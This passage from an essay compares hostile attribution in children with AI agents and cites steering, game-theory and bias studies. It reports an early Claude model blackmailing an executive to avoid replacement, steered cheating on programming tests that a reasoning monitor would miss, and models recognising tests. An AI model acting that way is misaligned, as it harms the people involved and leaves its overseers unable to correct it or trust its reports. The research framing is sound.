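| Overestimating a rival group's hostility | Competition between groups | Yes, in 26 countries | Learning what the rivals really think | Partly: blame depends on gender |

The AI tests are only loosely comparable to the human ones. For example, *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 11,270 personal disputes from a Reddit forum, changing the gender of the people involved. Most verdicts stayed the same, but making the affected person a woman multiplied the odds that a model blamed the other party by 2.7 to 9.2. A language model belongs to neither gender, so this looks more like a stereotype about who needs protection than suspicion of a rival.

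*Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025) found that AI agents in a simulated rivalry used more hateful language when their group was threatened. Their earlier bias against the other group did not reliably predict that language.

### Where the expectation comes from

Language models and mistreated children both form expectations from the cases they have learned from, and those expectations will mislead them wherever the cases are unrepresentative. This part of the parallel holds because it follows from how priors work, not from anything specific to children.

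But we can't tell from the parallel which way a model will err. Unlike Sam, who learns from his own encounters, a model learns from what people chose to write down, and post-training then changes how it responds. The text could make it too suspicious, yet the motive study found that models saw less malice than people did. Wu and Shi describe this as a different prior that idealises people. Evidence that aggressive children expect hostility is therefore a poor reason to predict that a language model will too.

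Agents trained against copies of themselves (self-play) may be more like the victimised child. In a competitive game, an opponent who blocks your path usually means to. An agent trained on such games might treat every obstruction as an attack when it moves to a warehouse where robots mostly get in each other's way by accident. This is an inference, not a published finding, and the agent may have learned to respond to obstruction without representing anyone's intent. Researchers could test this by training some agents against opponents that block deliberately and others against clumsy opponents that block equally often, then comparing them in the same warehouse.

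### Whether anything in a model resembles anger

Anger or fear may strengthen the link between hostile attribution and aggression in children, though the evidence is thin. A model doesn't have physical reactions such as a racing heart, but something else might affect its behaviour in a similar way.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, averaged its activations over the stories for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions to get a vector for each one. They then used these vectors to steer an early version of the model while it played an email assistant that learns a company executive is about to replace it and is having an affair.

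Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and subtracting the same amount of "calm" raised it to 66%. Subtracting "desperate" or adding "calm" in that amount reduced blackmail to zero. The "angry" vector increased blackmail only at low strength. At high strength, the model told the whole company about the executive's affair, which destroyed its leverage. These two behaviors resemble proactive aggression, which aims to gain something, and reactive aggression, which may not.

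Activations associated with emotions can therefore change what a model does, but it is less clear that they play the role anger plays in hostile attribution. Steering imposes a state from outside, so it doesn't show that an ordinary provocation would produce a state strong enough to affect behavior. The researchers found more "desperate" activation in versions of the story that led to more blackmail, but that is a correlation across six prompts. They also didn't measure how steering changed the model's interpretation of the executive's motives. In one unsteered run, the model wrote that the executive might want to wipe it to destroy evidence, then wrote that it shouldn't jump to conclusions. A more direct test would count how often a model steered toward anger accepts such an explanation.

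Anger also lasts in people, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues found no emotional state that persisted in the model's activations. The emotion vectors mostly tracked the emotion relevant to the text at that point. However, the provocation stays in the conversation, so the model can return to it. Post-training also made the "spiteful" vector less active and the "brooding" one more active. This suggests that the model became less prone to outbursts, but not necessarily more trusting.

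Work on smaller models is a reason for caution. In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) steered 23 models with emotion vectors while the models played games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Emotion vectors shifted the models' choices a good deal, but random vectors shifted them about as much. In one 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, for instance, the average shift was 30% of the available range with emotion vectors and 31% with random ones. Emotion vectors moved some models' choices in the direction expected of people more than random vectors did, but the net movement was at most about 7% of the range.

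General disruption can't easily explain the results with Claude, because "calm" and "desperate" had opposite effects. Even so, we can't be sure which part of an emotion matters. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) warns that pleasantness, arousal and dominance are hard to separate in a model. Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs* calls it debatable whether a model's emotional computations can teach us about those in brains. It is also debatable whether we can predict a model's behaviour from research on angry children.

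### Haste and short reasoning

In Rosset's theory, people first assume intent and need time to correct themselves. Similarly, a model that has to answer at once might give the most familiar explanation, while one that reasons first could consider whether the act was an accident. If so, developers could reduce this bias toward assuming intent by letting models reason more before they answer.

Published results don't support such a simple rule. In the repeated games described earlier, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube found that reasoning generally helped their model identify its opponent, but made it play worse against tit-for-tat. In later rounds, the model expressed less confusion whether or not its view of the opponent was correct. Lin and colleagues found that reasoning increased the effect of emotion vectors in 18 of the 23 models, from an average of about 22% of the range to 26%. They suggest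 that each step of reasoning can reinforce an early bias. Reasoning also increased the effect of random vectors, so it may just give any disturbance more chances to change the answer.

Each sentence a model writes while reasoning becomes part of its input, so a mistaken guess about someone's motive can serve as evidence for the next sentence. Letting a model reason for longer is therefore not much like giving a person more time. People can talk themselves into a suspicion too, but nobody in Rosset's experiment had more than five seconds to do it. A direct test would give models her ambiguous sentences under several limits on reasoning length, and use her clear-cut sentences to measure how much the models were guessing.

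### Suspicion that provokes hostility

The feedback loop is the part most likely to carry over to AI agents, because it depends on how others respond and not on where the suspicion came from. In the earlier example, Sam's bias eventually doubled the hostility he met. An agent that blocks a colleague's access after every lost file would probably get less cooperation too, whether it learned its suspicion from novels, from raters or from self-play.

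Two players using tit-for-tat show the loop in its simplest form, since each answers a defection with a defection. Some opponents never cooperate again after one defection, so a single mistaken retaliation can't be undone. But many counterparts react less strongly. People may ignore rudeness from software that they would resent from a colleague, and a fixed program won't react at all.

A lack of memory could weaken the loop or hide it. If neither side remembers the last encounter, the agent can't build up a grudge or a bad reputation. But if only the other side remembers, the agent will meet hostility with no record of having caused it. Even the ten-round record used by Tirapongprasert and colleagues could have this effect. If only the model defects in round 1 and both players defect from then on, by round 12 the record no longer shows who started it, though a person might still remember.

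### Shared errors and exploitation

A suspicious boy usually has peers with different expectations, who may tell him that another child only tripped. Copies of a language model give each other much less independent advice. If three reviewers each wrongly call an accident deliberate 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong in 10.4% of cases (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³). If they always make the same mistakes, the majority will be wrong in 20% of cases, however many reviewers there are.

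Using models from different developers may help less than we hope. Wu and Shi's ten models all differed from people in the same direction, and Sharma and colleagues' four models all favoured women. The sizes of these errors varied, so a mixed panel should still do somewhat better than identical copies. An advantage of shared errors is that developers who find one can correct it in every copy, whereas BrainPower had to be taught to each group of six children separately.

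The opposite error is too much charity, and an agent that makes it can be exploited. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that three models, all now old, cooperated more than people do in the prisoner's dilemma. One of them, Llama 2, switched abruptly to constant cooperation when its opponent's chance of defecting fell below 30%. With the payoffs given earlier, an opponent that defected 25% of the time would then average 3.5 points a round (0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 5), while Llama 2 would average 2.25. If the opponent always cooperated, both would average 3.

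A bully can learn how much a classmate will tolerate only through risky encounters. Someone with access to a copy of an AI agent could test it thousands of times in private, then exploit the deployed agent just below the level that triggers a response.

Accidental defections make deliberate ones easier to hide. In some of the tournaments in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), each move had a 10% chance of being reversed. A partner who always tried to cooperate would therefore appear to defect at least twice in ten rounds about 26% of the time. An agent with a short memory couldn't tell this partner from one who occasionally defected on purpose, although the difference would be obvious over the study's 1,000-round matches.

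### Comparing remedies

The best human remedy in the table is to tell people the truth about their rivals. A developer could easily do something similar for an agent by stating in the prompt how often files disappear because of a routine clean-up. Models can be very sensitive to such context, as Gemma was when Wu and Shi added one sentence about a grudge. The same sensitivity would let an attacker mislead the agent with a false claim about a grudge, so the agent needs to know which statements come from a reliable source.

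Developers could also train a model to give charitable explanations, as attribution retraining does with children. This carries the same risk of missing real hostility, and it might change only what the model reports. Wu and Shi argue that developers can correct exaggerated answers at the output, but that a weak internal representation of malice needs a different remedy. If developers made the model mention malice more often without strengthening that representation, its answers would become less faithful to it.

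Researchers can use a model's activations to check what it represents and to change it, which has no real equivalent in children. But the changes also have unintended effects, as they did in Wu and Shi's steering experiment. In Claude, steering with the "calm" vector reduced blackmail but made the model more likely to agree with users when it shouldn't.

Reading the model's reasoning is less intrusive, but so far it has been less effective. Lin and colleagues trained a classifier to flag suspect reasoning and had the model reconsider its choice, which reduced the effect of emotion steering by only 4% to 9%. When Sofroniew and colleagues made Claude cheat on programming tests by adding the "desperate" vector, its written reasoning showed no clear sign of desperation, so a monitor looking for emotional language would have missed the vector's effect.

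A rule about how an agent responds may be safer than trying to perfect its judgment. Like the BrainPower rule about fetching an adult, it could require the agent to ask a person before locking anyone out. This limits the damage from a false alarm and still alerts someone to a real attack. Asking takes time, and an attacker could abuse the delay, but the rule works even when the agent is wrong about intent.

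### Changed answers and changed behaviour

Computer training can change how people interpret ambiguous faces and stories, but the 2024 commentary concluded that it doesn't work by itself as a treatment for aggression. Some of the reasons may not apply to models. For example, a boy may lose his temper before he has thought about the other person's intent, whereas a model that writes out its view of a colleague before acting can at least use that view when it acts. In Tirapongprasert and colleagues' games, the model's beliefs about its opponent usually settled before its decision did, and its moves were generally better when those beliefs were correct.

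But the model's move doesn't always depend on its belief about the opponent's strategy. Against an opponent that chose at random, the same model identified the strategy only 26% of the time but still gave the best move a probability of 87%, so correcting its belief would have changed little about how it played.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, found a clearer gap between words and choices in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Steering it towards altruism changed both. When it could share $100, its average gift rose from $15 to as much as $55. Steering it towards forgiveness made its answers sound more forgiving, as rated by another model, but made some of its choices less forgiving. In a game with a partner who had betrayed it, for example, it talked about rebuilding trust but sent only about $30, less than it sent without steering. Sending less might be a sensible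 way to rebuild trust, but anyone who read only the ratings would have expected it to send more.

Sun and Zhang also found that the vectors for a model's own conduct and for its expectations of others were partly distinct. Hostile attribution is an expectation about others, so training that corrects it could leave the agent's conduct largely unchanged. Until a test shows otherwise, we should expect a gap between a model's expectations of others and its own conduct. This inference goes beyond what Sun and Zhang tested, since they don't report whether changing the model's expectations also changed its choices.

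A suitable test would train some copies of a model on balanced explanations of accidental and deliberate harm, and others on unrelated material. Each copy would then do ordinary office work in which another agent sometimes deletes its files, by accident or on purpose. In some runs, researchers would ask the copy why a file had disappeared. In others, they would skip the question, so that answering it couldn't influence the copy's actions, and only record whether the copy asked about the missing file, restored it or blocked the other agent.

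Suppose the training halves the share of accidental deletions that the copies call deliberate, from 40% to 20%. If the copies block the other agent after half of the deletions they consider deliberate and a tenth of the rest, blocking after accidental deletions should fall from 26% to 18%. If it stays at 26%, the training has changed only what the copies say about the deletions. If blocking after deliberate deletions also falls, the copies have become more trusting in general rather than better at recognizing accidents.

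The researchers should repeat the test with different instructions and memory formats, as *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* does with the prisoner's dilemma. They should also make the test look like routine work, so that the model is less likely to recognise it as a test. Sofroniew and colleagues had to use an early version of Claude for their blackmail scenario because the finished version recognised tests too often to engage in blackmail.
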